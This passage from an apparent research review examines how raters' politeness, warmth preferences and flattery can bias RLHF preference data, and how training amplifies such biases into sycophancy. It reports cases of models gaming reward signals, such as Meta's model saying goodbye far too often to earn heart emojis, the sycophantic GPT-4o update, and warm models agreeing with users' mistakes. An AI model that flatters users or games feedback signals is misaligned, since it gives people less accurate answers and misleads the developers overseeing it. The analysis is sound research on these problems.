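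Aharoni and Fridlund also use the threshold model to suggest that a partner labelled "human" needs few cues to get a social reaction, while a computer needs much richer ones to get the same reaction. The label should therefore matter less with today's chatbots, which give richer cues, than with the scripts of 2003. Label effects are indeed smaller in recent studies (mostly between 0.2 and 0.5) than in Shechtman and Horowitz's (about 1.1), but most of the recent studies collected ratings, while Shechtman and Horowitz counted remarks. A fair comparison would repeat their experiment with both the old scripts and a modern language model.

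The model's other prediction, that labels change deliberate reactions but not automatic ones, is hard to check because researchers disagree about which reactions are automatic. If smiling is automatic, Aharoni and Fridlund's results contradict the model, because the label changed how people smiled but had no clear effect on their deliberate ratings. But Aharoni and Fridlund regard smiles as messages to the interviewer, which would make smiling more deliberate. Unless researchers classify the reactions before they see the results, they can make almost any pattern fit the prediction.

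The findings divide more neatly by what people were judging. Labels had little detectable effect on how expert a partner seemed, but a larger effect on whether it seemed to care and how much effort people made for it. This resembles the pooled result that people value machines for what they can do but not for their own sake. The pattern is imperfect, since Festor and colleagues also found a small penalty in ratings of the overall quality of advice.

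### Effects that were never that large

Selective publication could explain why an effect fades even if neither people nor machines have changed. It fits the politeness effect well, since a very large early result disappeared in a bigger study. It fits the label experiments less well, because Zhao's repeat produced a slightly larger effect than the original, and Tey and colleagues found almost the same effect twice in preregistered experiments with hundreds of people. It also cannot easily explain a reversal, such as the loss of benefit when a chatbot claims too much humanity.

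Fading novelty and selective publication would both make effects smaller in newer studies, so researchers cannot tell from a downward trend which is responsible. A large politeness experiment on an unfamiliar machine could separate the two explanations. Researchers might recruit people who have never used a household robot, have them rate one when either the robot or a separate device asks, and repeat the procedure after several months of use. If novelty explains the effect, people should give kinder ratings when the robot itself asks, but only at first. If the original effect came mostly from small samples, it should make little difference at either point which device asks.

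Testing the threshold model requires an even larger study, because the model concerns how the effect of a label changes with how realistic the machine is. Detecting a change of 0.2 in that effect between a crude chatbot and a realistic one requires nearly 800 people in each of four groups, or more than 3,000 in total.

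## How can a social reaction get into a preference label?

Whatever its cause, a social reaction to a chatbot can affect training only if it changes a judgment that a developer records. Some reactions don't affect which of two answers people choose, but others do, and training can then turn a mild preference among raters into a strong habit in the model. The arithmetic below illustrates the difference with round numbers that nobody has measured in real raters.

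### Quality, leniency and warmth

Suppose a rater's opinion of a response is the sum of three parts:

opinion = q + c + b × h

Here q is the quality of the response, c is the rater's general leniency towards the machine, and h is the amount of some social feature in the response, such as warmth. The weight b is the credit a rater gives for each unit of that feature, beyond anything it adds to quality. The politeness that Nass and his co-workers reported would be a positive c, and a liking for friendly wording would be a positive b.

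In a pairwise comparison, the Bradley-Terry formula depends only on the difference between the two opinions:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid((q_A + c + b × h_A) − (q_B + c + b × h_B))
= sigmoid((q_A − q_B) + b × (h_A − h_B))

Leniency cancels in a comparison because it raises the scores of both responses equally, but warmth can differ between them. Suppose response A is worse than B by 0.5 in quality but one unit warmer, and b, the credit raters give per unit of warmth, is 0.8. Without that credit, A would win sigmoid(−0.5), or 38 per cent of comparisons. With it, A wins sigmoid(0.3), or 57 per cent. A reward model trained on these choices will learn to score the worse answer higher, and more data of the same kind will make that ranking more certain.

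A thumbs up involves no second response, so nothing cancels:

P(thumbs up) = sigmoid(q + c + b × h)

A rater who would give a thumbs up 60 per cent of the time with no leniency would do so 71 per cent of the time with a leniency of 0.5. The same leniency would not change any pairwise choices. One unit of warmth alone would raise the 60 per cent to 77 per cent, and warmth and leniency together would raise it to 85 per cent.

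A leniency of 0.5 corresponds to an effect size d of about 0.28. When Heyselaar repeated the politeness experiment on a desktop computer, the upper end of the interval was 0.31, so the leniency in this example is close to the largest value consistent with that experiment.

The model separates quality from warmth more neatly than real raters can. Someone who has just lost a parent may need a warm answer, and then warmth should count toward q. The model also doesn't explain why raters give extra credit. They may be responding to the chatbot as they would to a person, or they may just enjoy the style, as a reader might enjoy a lively textbook. b could also be negative, and we need evidence to determine its sign for a human-like tone or for flattery.

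### Where leniency can still do damage

OpenAI relied on the cancellation when it trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) shifted all the reward model's scores so that human-written answers averaged zero. This changed none of the predicted choices. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), shifts that differ from prompt to prompt don't change the predicted choices either. A rater's leniency therefore doesn't affect comparisons within a conversation, even if the rater is lenient only in emotional conversations.

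Leniency has to apply equally to both responses, though. If a developer builds a pair from two separate ratings, one from a generous user and one from a strict user, the generous user's response may win only because of that user's leniency, c. Rating scales also have a maximum, so a rater who starts every score near it has little room to rate a much better answer higher.

If people rate more leniently at certain moments, and the responses at those moments have something in common, a reward model may learn to reward that shared feature when the higher ratings came from the rater's mood. Pairwise comparisons avoid this because the rater sees both responses at the same moment.

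### How training enlarges a bias

During fine-tuning, developers usually also penalise the language model for moving far from its starting version. They measure the distance by Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities that the two versions give to each response. The strength of the penalty, written λ here, is also called the temperature. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use the known solution for a model that strikes this balance perfectly:

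new probability of a response ∝ old probability × exp(reward / λ)

Only the difference in reward between two responses to the same prompt matters. If they are equally good and one is a unit warmer, the reward model scores the warmer one 0.8 higher. At a temperature of 0.2, training multiplies the odds of the warmer response by exp(0.8 / 0.2), or about 55. If the starting model used the warm style 10 per cent of the time, the odds rise from 1:9 to 55:9, so the trained model uses it 86 per cent of the time.

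The table repeats the calculation for other temperatures. Its last column starts from a model that uses both styles equally often.

| Temperature λ | Odds multiplied by | Warm style, starting from 10% | Warm style, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2 | 20% | 69% |
| 0.5 | 5.0 | 35% | 83% |
| 0.2 | 55 | 86% | 98% |
| 0.1 | 2,981 | 99.7% | over 99.9% |

With b at 0.8, raters choose the warmer of two equally good responses 69 per cent of the time. At a temperature of 1, a model that began by using both styles equally ends up using the warm style 69 per cent of the time too. At lower temperatures, it uses the warm style more often than raters chose it. At 0.2, it hardly ever produces the less warm response, which raters preferred in almost a third of comparisons.

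Training can also spread a style that makes answers worse. The warm response that was 0.5 lower in quality still gets a reward 0.3 higher, so training with a temperature of 0.2 raises its share from 10 to 33 per cent.

To predict how much a model will exaggerate, we need to know the scale of the rewards as well as the temperature λ. *Reward Bias Substitution* points out that doubling every reward has the same effect as halving λ.

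Even a bias that few raters share can matter. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) ask what happens if stressful working conditions change some raters' preferences. The same arithmetic applies to a social reaction. In one example, a fifth of the judgments come from affected raters, who are 15 percentage points more likely to choose a certain kind of response. The overall preference for that kind moves from 50 to 53 per cent, and the reward difference from 0 to 0.12. At a temperature of 0.2, that would multiply the odds by 1.8, so a style found in 10 per cent of responses would rise to 17 per cent. Unlike random errors, a shift in one direction does not average out in a large dataset. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk stress that nobody has yet measured the size of such an effect in a real system.

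### Picking the best of several answers

Developers can also use a reward model without this kind of fine-tuning. In best-of-N sampling, the language model writes N responses and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one. If all the responses are equally good and each has a 10 per cent chance of being warm, the method returns a warm one whenever the sample contains at least one. The chance of that is 1 − 0.9ᴺ, or 34 per cent for four responses and 81 per cent for 16. The size of b makes no difference here, because any advantage in score is enough. In practice quality also varies, and a difference in quality would often outweigh a small b.

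In part of the work described in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), Anthropic showed raters responses that a reward model had already selected, usually from sixteen candidates. The reward model was trained on raters' earlier preferences, so those preferences influenced which responses later raters could choose between.

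### What the amplification depends on

Shapira and colleagues show that training makes a trait more common if, among the starting model's responses to a prompt, the trait tends to go with a high value of exp(reward / λ). With a weak push from training, the trait becomes more common if responses with it have a higher average reward. With a strong push, a few responses with extremely high rewards can outweigh the average and reverse the result.

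The starting model must also show the trait in some responses but not others, because reweighting its responses cannot change how often a trait appears if the model always or never shows it. A social preference should therefore have the most effect where the model's tone varies most between responses.

Shapira and colleagues tested whether the rule predicts the direction of change, using agreement with a user's mistake as the trait. They sorted prompts by whether reward models scored agreeing answers higher or lower on average than correcting ones. When they picked the highest-scoring response from larger and larger sets, agreement rose on the prompts where agreeing answers scored higher and fell on the others. This supports the claim that optimisation follows the reward gap, but the formulas assume unlimited data and perfect optimisation. Real training has neither, so it may enlarge a bias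 by more or less than the table shows.

One common check on training would miss a social bias that most raters share. Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and fine-tuned language models against one while scoring the results with the other. The two reward models agreed well until about 150,000 training samples, after which the one used for training gave scores that were too high. The check works because each half of the data has its own accidental quirks. If most raters liked warmth, that preference would be in both halves, and the two reward models would still agree about it.

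### Hearts and goodbyes

The clearest public example of a social gesture used as a training signal comes from Meta. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on the heart emojis that users of the Meta AI chatbot can attach to a reply. Only about 0.1 per cent of replies received one. The training set contained a million replies, 100,000 of them with hearts. The researchers treated the rest as negative examples, although most users who left no heart had probably not thought about leaving one.

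The researchers then fine-tuned three versions of a Llama model. All three were rewarded for helpfulness and safety in the same proportions, but the weight on predicted hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. They randomly assigned users to the versions, and each version answered at least a million prompts. Compared with the zero-weight version, the 0.1 version received 9.7 per cent more hearts and the 0.3 version received 28 per cent more, a rise from 0.10 to 0.13 per cent of replies. The 0.3 version also scored 16 per cent lower on helpfulness.

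Replies became more cheerful and contained more exclamation marks, but hardly changed in length. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. We would expect this if b were positive for warmth, though users may also have found warmer replies more useful in such conversations.

The models also began to say goodbye too often. The word "bye" appeared in 0.7 per cent of replies from the version with no weight on hearts, 2.0 per cent from the middle version and 2.8 per cent from the strongest. In some conversations the strongest version said goodbye in every reply. Replies containing "bye" had been twice as likely as average to receive a heart in the training data, and giving hearts the most weight made such replies four times as common.

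Han and colleagues observed that people often give a heart to close a conversation on a warm note. A likely explanation is that users were more generous at the end of a chat, when replies naturally contain goodbyes, and the reward model attributed their hearts to the goodbyes. In the terms of the model above, c was higher at certain moments and the reward model treated the increase as part of b. The reward model's input included up to ten earlier turns, which helped distinguish a natural ending from an abrupt one, but not enough to prevent the error. If users had compared two replies to the same message, their good mood would have helped both equally.

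### Five ways of collecting judgments

Methods of collecting preference data differ in who rates, whether the raters took part in the conversation, and who asks for their opinion. The table lists five methods and shows where leniency (c) and the credit for social features (b) could enter the labels. These are only possibilities, since none of these projects measured either one.

| Method | Who rates | Their own conversation? | Who asks | Leniency c | Social weight b |
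|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic) | Paid crowdworkers | Yes | A form in the chat window | Cancels | Can enter |
| InstructGPT (OpenAI) | About 40 contractors | Mostly not | A separate labelling task | Cancels in rankings, can enter quality scores | Can enter |
| Public arena | Visitors to the site | Yes | The site's voting buttons | Cancels | Can enter |
| PRISM | 1,500 paid participants | Yes | Sliders on the study page | Can enter scores, cancels when one person's scores are compared | Can enter |
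| Thumbs or hearts in a product | Users who choose to react | Yes | Usually nobody; the button is always there | Can enter | Can enter |

Unlike the computer in the original politeness experiment, the chatbot does not ask for the rating in its own words in any of the five. But the buttons and forms are usually on the same screen as the chatbot, and users may not distinguish them from it.

### Raters inside the conversation

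To build the HH-RLHF ("helpful and harmless") dataset, crowdworkers chatted with a model and chose between two replies at every turn. The conversation then continued from the reply they chose. Unlike an outside rater, they therefore had a reason to prefer replies that would make the rest of the conversation more pleasant.

About 20 crowdworkers produced some 80 per cent of the early data, so any weight it gives to social cues largely reflects the taste of those 20 people. Bai and colleagues mostly let the crowdworkers decide what "helpful" meant, but wrote in the detailed instructions that the AI should always be "polite and friendly", so a crowdworker who chose the friendlier reply may simply have been following instructions. They also discouraged irrelevant chatter and told raters never to reward the AI for pretending to have a life of its own, which would count against some other social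 cues.

In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), people also judged replies in their own conversations. The 1,500 participants, born in 75 countries, talked to 21 language models about subjects of their choice. Up to four models answered the opening message, and participants rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The slider recorded a score from 1 to 100, which participants could not see. The conversation then continued with the highest-rated model, which offered two replies at each turn.

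Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that such scores are harder to compare between people than rankings are, because a lenient person's 70 may mean the same as a strict person's 55. But each person rated several answers to the same message, so researchers can remove the effect of leniency by turning the scores into rankings. If they had only rankings, they could not recover the scores.

After each conversation, participants also rated how well their favourite model had performed, and these ratings bunched near the top of the scale. People were judging a model they had already picked as the best of up to four, so we would expect high ratings even if they weren't being polite.

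Arena, where visitors also judge answers to their own prompts, has offered a tie button. Someone who dislikes calling either answer worse can choose a tie, which is a kind of politeness the simple model leaves out. The site would lose some information from such a tie, but the tie would not favour either answer.

### Raters outside it

Most of the prompts for InstructGPT came from OpenAI's customers. Contractors ranked between four and nine answers at a time, which gave up to 36 pairs per ranking. They had to guess what the customer wanted, and Ouyang and colleagues warn that some of these guesses may have been wrong. Any warmth in the answers was not directed at the contractors, and they never had to continue the conversation. Both facts might make b smaller than in HH-RLHF, but the two projects differ in too many other ways for a comparison of their data to settle this.

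The contractors also gave answers an overall quality score from 1 to 7, which OpenAI used to evaluate its models. Leniency could raise these scores, though it would not affect the training comparisons.

A reward model trained on the preferences of four-fifths of the contractors predicted the choices of the remaining fifth 69.6 per cent of the time, compared with 72.4 per cent for the contractors it had been trained on. The contractors therefore had many preferences in common, and these can include social biases.

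Shapira and colleagues conjecture that reward models become more sycophantic when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers. They reason that people who hold a mistaken belief will prefer answers that share it, while a separate rater may not hold the belief. They did not test this, which would require having the prompt writer and an outsider compare the same two answers. Anthropic came close when it had crowdworkers review each other's conversations, including the choices between replies. But Bai and colleagues used the reviews to check the quality of the work, and did not report whether the workers who had the conversations preferred warmer or more agreeable replies than the reviewers did.

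### Practice in 2025 and 2026

In *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook, Lambert reports that professional workforces produce the datasets for the most popular language models. Developers usually buy the data from specialised companies and agree detailed instructions with them. A typical small contract costs about $500,000 and runs for six weeks. In longer conversations, it is difficult to have one person write the prompts and another judge the replies, because somebody has to pick a reply before the conversation can continue. First-party judgments, made by the person who wrote the prompt, therefore have a practical advantage, whatever their biases.

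Some developers train on ratings of single responses as well as the usual comparisons between responses, which can let raters' general leniency into training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company combines several reward signals, for things such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI withdrew the update within days because the model had become noticeably sycophantic. Its earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), says that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. The update also included other changes, so the episode does not show how much the thumbs ratings contributed.

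Human judgments also influence which models developers release. Before launching an update, OpenAI tests it on a small number of users and looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. The April update did well in these tests. If the company assigns users to the old and new versions at random, both groups should be equally lenient on average, so c cancels out, but the social weight b still affects the comparison. If training has made a model warmer because users reward warmth, the change will count as an improvement in a test that measures the same users' approval.

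Meta found that the average score from its heart model on 10,000 fixed prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in real hearts across ten model versions. Han and colleagues suggest using the score to help decide which versions to release, alongside separate checks on helpfulness, accuracy and safety. According to Lambert, Arena's revenue reached a rate of about $100 million a year in 2026, roughly eight months after it began selling A/B testing to companies. A developer that picks the version with the most votes is applying best-of-N selection to whole models, and can favour a social style even if it never trains on the votes.

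Some preference labels come from AI systems, which have no reason to be polite to the model they are judging. But an AI judge trained on human preferences could have learned the human raters' social reactions along with their preference for clear explanations.

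## Do raters prefer answers that sound human?

If raters favor answers for sounding human, training will produce more of them. Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025), in *HUMT DUMT*, examined more than 400,000 examples from public datasets and found that, in most contexts, the responses raters preferred sounded slightly less human than the ones they rejected. Yet in August 2025, when OpenAI withdrew a model that many users considered warm, users complained so strongly that the company brought it back within days.

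### "She said" or "it said"

Human-like tone is the degree to which a text reads as if a particular person were speaking. Cheng and colleagues measure it with GPT-2, an early language model that can calculate how probable a piece of text is. They place "He said", "She said" or "It said" in front of a response and compare the results:

human-like tone = log( P("He said" or "She said" + text) / P("It said" + text) )

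The score is calculated from only the first 300 characters of each response. "Hello!" gets a positive score because GPT-2 assigns it a higher probability after "she said" than after "it said", while computer code gets a negative score. High-scoring texts contain more pronouns, especially "I", and more warm language. Low-scoring texts contain more numbers, longer words and longer sentences. In ordinary English, "it said" often introduces a statement by a company or a report, so a text may score low because it sounds official, even if it doesn't sound like a machine.

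To check the measure, the researchers asked four students to judge whether 60 model responses and 60 texts from the web seemed to come from a human-like source. The students agreed well (a Fleiss' kappa above 0.6, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), and the texts that most of them called human-like scored higher. However, the students worked on closely related research and may have shared the researchers' idea of what sounds human. In another check, people's answers scored 4 per cent higher than language models' answers to the same prompts in one dataset, and 1 per cent higher in another.

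### The five datasets

The table shows how much the preferred responses differed from the rejected ones.

| Dataset | Who judged | What they judged | Human-like tone of preferred responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 1,500 paid participants | Models' replies in their own conversations | 4% lower |
| LMSys Chatbot Arena | Visitors from about 14,000 IP addresses | Models' answers to their own prompts | 1% lower |
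| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers | A model's replies in their own conversations | 1% lower |
| Stanford Human Preferences (SHP) | Reddit users | Comments written by other people | 2% lower |
| UltraFeedback | A language model | Models' answers | 1% lower |

These percentages are easy to misread. The figure for PRISM means that the ratio of the two probabilities was 4 per cent lower for preferred responses, which corresponds to a gap of 0.04 in the score. It does not mean that people chose the less human-like response 4 per cent more often, and Cheng and colleagues do not report how often they did. (The paper's worked example gives the higher score to the preferred responses, but this seems to be a slip, because its conclusion and charts show the reverse.)

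All five differences are statistically significant, but in datasets this large even a tiny difference would be. The texts in the students' check had scores from roughly −0.2 to 0.3, so the gap of 0.01 in three of the datasets is very small.

Only PRISM, the Arena data and HH-RLHF record how people judged machines. Cheng and colleagues left SHP out of their later training experiment because its posts are not prompts to a language model.

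Greetings and mathematical questions were exceptions. When people greeted a chatbot in PRISM, the replies they preferred were 3 per cent more human-like, though this difference was not significant. The Arena data showed no significant difference either way on mathematical questions. In PRISM, preferences did not differ significantly by race, gender, age or familiarity with language models.

Another exception is RewardBench, which tests whether a model can identify the better of two answers. In its chat section, a quarter of the overall score, the answers marked as correct are significantly more human-like than the wrong ones. But in one set of maths problems, the word "I" appears in 94 per cent of the wrong answers and almost none of the right ones. A reward model could do well on those problems without checking the maths, by giving lower scores to answers that contain "I".

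### Tone or content?

Cheng and colleagues compared responses to the same prompts, so differences between prompts cannot explain the result. But the responses differed in much more than tone. In one Arena example, a user asked how to make some code asynchronous and preferred a response that listed several methods to one that said "No problem, I can help you with that!" In another, a user asked for the model's age and preferred a response that said it was an AI to one that claimed to be 30. Both users could have made these choices without caring about tone, because the rejected answers were useless or false.

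The Arena and PRISM datasets each contain comparisons among more than 20 models of very different quality. If the weaker models' responses were more likely to include aimless chat or made-up details of a human life, preferred responses would have a less human-like tone even if raters didn't care about tone.

Length is another possible explanation. Longer texts tended to get lower scores for human-like tone, so if raters favoured longer answers, they would also have favoured less human-like ones. Cheng and colleagues do not report a comparison between responses of equal length. Using only the first 300 characters does not solve the problem, because a detailed answer may begin differently from a short one.

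People may also want more information for the same amount of reading. An answer that begins with a compliment and an offer of help takes longer to reach the point. This preference is hard to separate from one about tone, because removing the pleasantries makes an answer both denser and less human-like.

Two of the datasets do not record people's reactions to machines. Reddit users preferred less human-like comments, but people had written the comments, so the users can't have been objecting to a machine pretending to be human. The language model that labelled UltraFeedback showed a similar preference, although it may have learned this from human judgments. Both results suggest that at least part of the pattern comes from a general preference for informative writing.

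In the datasets, answers that sound more human tend to get less approval, but quality isn't held constant. We therefore can't determine from this pattern the sign of b, the extra credit for a social feature in the earlier model.

### Training a model to sound less human

Cheng and colleagues also used their measure to select 500 pairs of responses from PRISM, the Arena data and UltraFeedback in which the preferred response was the less human-like one. They fine-tuned a small Llama model on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. For comparison, they trained another copy on 500 randomly chosen pairs.

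The new model, DumT, produced less human-like answers than either the original or the comparison model. The comparison model's answers were also less human-like than the original's, which suggests that ordinary preference data can make a model sound less human even when nobody selects for tone.

The claim that the method preserves performance is true of the overall score on RewardBench but not of every ability. DumT scored 0.70 overall, compared with 0.65 for the original model and 0.67 for the comparison model. But on one set of easy chat questions, the score fell from 0.91 to 0.12, though the comparison model's score also fell, to 0.22. On harmless requests that a model might mistake for dangerous ones, DumT scored 0.49, while both of the others scored 0.74.

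Raters did not clearly prefer the new model, DumT, to the original. For 500 prompts on which DumT's answer was noticeably less human-like, three raters compared it with the original model's answer. By majority vote, DumT won 40 per cent of the comparisons and the original won 36 per cent, a difference that was not significant. The rest had no clear winner. Cheng and colleagues say this study replicates their main result on a small scale, but it is also compatible with raters having no preference. DumT did best on PRISM prompts, where it won 44 per cent of comparisons and the original won 35 per cent.

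Some raters explained their choices in optional comments. Cheng and colleagues quote people who liked the original model because it was friendlier or "less robotic". Others found DumT's answers less wordy, more detailed or more honest about what an AI is. In response to a prompt about how to tell a five-year-old about a death in the family, the original model began by saying it was sorry. A rater disliked "the AI implying that it's sorry since they do not feel things". Another complained that an explanation of why the sky is blue had "bestie vibes". Cheng and colleagues do not say how common each reason was.

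### The return of GPT-4o

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT. GPT-4o had been the default for most users, and *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (Willison, 2025) described its loss as the biggest complaint in a Reddit discussion with OpenAI's staff. According to Notebookcheck, many long-time users found GPT-4o warmer and more conversational, and GPT-5 colder and more mechanical. *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2025) reported that some users had treated their favourite models as therapists, friends or romantic partners.

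OpenAI soon restored GPT-4o for paying users. Ticong (2025) reported in *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised a warmer tone.

But warmth was only one of the complaints. Windows Report's *OpenAI to Bring Back GPT-4o After GPT-5 Backlash* notes that people had built their workflows around the old model and lost it without warning. Developers complained about performance, and a fault on launch day made GPT-5 seem less capable than it was. GPT-5 reached more than 700 million people, so even hundreds of thousands of protesters would have been well under 1 per cent of users, and we don't know what the others preferred.

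Some people remained attached to GPT-4o for much longer. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT again in February 2026, and eight months later supporters were still campaigning to save it, according to a Chinese article, 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026). One proposed that OpenAI release the finished model so that others could run it. But Blake's *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (2026) reports that when OpenAI announced the retirement of GPT-5.6 in November 2026, users mourned that model too and called its replacement inferior. People may object to losing a model because they are used to it, as well as because it is particularly warm.

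Studies of companionship show more directly that some people want a relationship with a chatbot. *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026) studied 16 people who had been in romantic relationships with AI companions, some of which were general-purpose chatbots. For *我的AI恋人，消失在这个夏天* ("My AI lover disappeared this summer"), 姜 (2026) interviewed users after at least two major platforms in China removed their user-created companions. Some tried to move years of conversations to other programs, while others believed a copy would not be the same companion. Both works drew on people who already had strong attachments, so they don't measure how common such attachments are.

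In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,028 British adults, chosen to match the population in age, gender and race. A third had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, and 4 per cent did so daily. Most used general-purpose models such as ChatGPT.

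### A month with a friendlier model

Those adults then took part in an experiment that varied how much "relationship-seeking" behaviour a Llama model showed, such as humour, simulated emotion, claims of personal experience and signs of interest in the user. Kirk and colleagues found a pattern in the model's internal calculations that corresponded to this behaviour. By adding or subtracting the pattern, they made five versions of the model, ranging from cold and formal to very sociable. Participants could not easily undo this adjustment by asking the model to behave differently, as they could have with an instruction to be friendly.

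Each participant talked to one randomly assigned version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Half discussed emotional and personal topics, and the other half discussed British politics. After every conversation, they rated the model from 0 to 100.

| Rating | Advantage of relationship-seeking over relationship-avoiding versions, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Engaging | 7.4 (5.4 to 9.5) |
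| Likeable | 5.4 (3.4 to 7.5) |
| Helpful | 0.2 (−1.9 to 2.3) |

People enjoyed the sociable versions more but did not find them more helpful. They liked the moderately sociable version best and reacted less well to the most sociable one. The researchers estimated that the typical model released in 2025 fell between the unmodified Llama model and the moderately sociable version.

The appeal also faded. Participants rated relationship-seeking models 11 points more engaging in the first conversation but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth, having grown a little tired of them and warmed to the formal ones. Helpfulness ratings showed no such change. Kirk and colleagues conclude that the short-term preferences developers usually collect overestimate how much people will like such behaviour in the long run.

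People with a relationship-seeking model, however, showed signs of growing attachment. They were sadder when each week's conversations ended, by 6 points on average, and this gap widened over the month. They also became more interested in seeking AI companionship in future. At the end, 44 per cent of participants chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the model, most commonly those with the moderately sociable version. But after four weeks, the relationship-seeking models had no detectable effect on people's emotional or social health.

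### Why the findings differ

The two sets of findings measure slightly different things. Cheng and colleagues also built a measure of warmth, which compares phrases such as "The friend said" and "The stranger said". Human-like tone correlated strongly with social closeness (0.87) but only moderately with warmth (0.45). Preferred responses in PRISM were 6 per cent lower in closeness but only 1 per cent lower in warmth, and in the other four datasets the difference in warmth rounded to zero. People could easily dislike social closeness in a model and still want it to be warm.

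The effect of sounding human also depends on what people are judging. In much of HH-RLHF, raters had to choose the more helpful reply, and someone who asks an Arena model for code will probably judge whether the code works. The month-long experiment suggests that a sociable manner makes a model more enjoyable but hardly affects such judgments. This would also explain why Meta's model became more cheerful when the company trained it to earn heart emojis, since a heart is closer to a rating of likeability than of usefulness. In the earlier model, b may be positive when people report how much they like a model and close to zero when they report how helpful it is.

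Raters preferred less human-like replies even in personal conversations, where we might expect them to want warmth. Preferred replies were 4 per cent less human-like in PRISM conversations about relationships and 1 per cent less human-like in Arena conversations about life advice. Some of these users may have been asking general questions, though, and a person in distress could react differently.

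Longer use cannot explain why the datasets show a preference for less human-like answers. People in the experiment found relationship-seeking models most appealing in the first conversation, and most preference data also comes from short encounters, so the datasets should, if anything, overstate the appeal of a sociable model. Longer use better explains the protests over GPT-4o. In the experiment, people's attachment grew while their enjoyment declined, so someone could miss a model badly without rating its answers above those of its replacement.

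It also does not seem to matter much that the people who complained about GPT-4o were judging their own conversations. The raters in PRISM, the Arena data and HH-RLHF were also first-party raters, and PRISM showed the strongest preference for less human-like replies. The participants who compared DumT with the original model were third-party raters, and they had no clear preference. These results do not support the idea that first-party raters generally favour a human-like tone. They also do not show that taking part in a conversation makes people dislike it, because the projects differ in many other ways.

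Finally, an average can hide a preference for moderation. If people like some sociability but dislike too much, they will choose the friendlier of two cold answers and the more restrained of two effusive ones. A dataset with more effusive pairs than cold ones would show a preference for less human-like answers, even though the same people would be unhappy with a completely impersonal model.

### What warmth does to accuracy

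A preference for warm answers would matter less if warmth changed only the style. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested this with five models, including GPT-4o. They collected real conversations with chatbots, rewrote the models' replies to be warmer while trying to keep the content the same, and fine-tuned the models on the results. According to an earlier version of the paper, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), they used the warmth measure from Cheng and colleagues' study to confirm that the training had worked. Human raters also found the new replies warmer.

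The researchers then asked the original and the warm models factual questions, including medical ones. On questions with no added personal remarks, warmth training raised the error rate by an average of 7.4 percentage points, with increases of 8.6 points on medical questions and 4.9 points on trivia. The paper's abstract gives a higher range of 10 to 30 points. When the user also expressed sadness, the gap between the warm and original models grew to 11.9 points. It was 11 points when the user suggested a wrong answer, so some of the added errors came from the warm models agreeing more with users.

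Ibrahim and colleagues checked several other explanations. The warm models gave shorter answers, but adjusting for length reduced the average increase only to 7.0 points. Three models fine-tuned on "cold" versions of the same replies did about as well as before or better, so fine-tuning alone did not explain the increase. The warm models also did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, apart from one small model on one test, so a developer who relied on those tests could miss the problem.

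A small preference for warmth could make a model less accurate, because a rater comparing two medical answers may be unable to tell which is correct but can easily tell which is kinder. However, Ibrahim and colleagues trained their models on rewritten replies, so they did not test whether raters' choices would have this effect.

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that models may learn the connection between warmth and inaccuracy from human writing, in which people often soften unpleasant truths to protect a relationship. If so, different training examples might weaken it. Cheung and Yang (2026) explore this idea for a safety problem in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*. They found that warmth training also makes it easier to trick models into producing harmful material, though Ibrahim and colleagues had found no such weakness when they made harmful requests. Cheung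 and Yang rewrote the users' messages to be less agreeable and paired them with warm, calming replies, so that the model could learn to stay kind without giving in. It is still unclear whether such examples would also prevent the loss of accuracy.

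## Does flattery win ratings, and does training increase it?

A chatbot can please people by being warm, but also by praising their work or taking their side. CASA predicts that praise from a machine will please people even when they know it means nothing, and Fogg and Nass tested this directly.

### Praise that carried no information

In *Silicon sycophants*, Fogg and Nass (1997) had 41 people work on a task with a computer that gave each of them sincere praise, flattery, or generic feedback. Those who were flattered knew that the computer's compliments did not depend on how well they did.

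The flattered participants were in a better mood, thought they had performed better, and rated both the interaction and the computer more positively than people who received generic feedback. People who received sincere praise reacted similarly. Fogg and Nass concluded that flattery from a computer can have the same general effects as flattery from a person, but their experiment had no human flatterer, and they relied on earlier psychological research for the comparison.

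If the groups were about equal, each had around 14 people, so a difference between two of them had to be nearly 0.8 standard deviations to reach significance. With groups that small, the study could easily miss a medium-sized difference, so it provides little evidence that flattery works as well as sincere praise.

The design rules out the ordinary explanation that participants felt better because they had learned their work was good. The praise did not depend on their work, so it gave them no information about it. But the flattered participants also thought they had done better. Some may not have fully believed the warning and so treated the praise partly as information.

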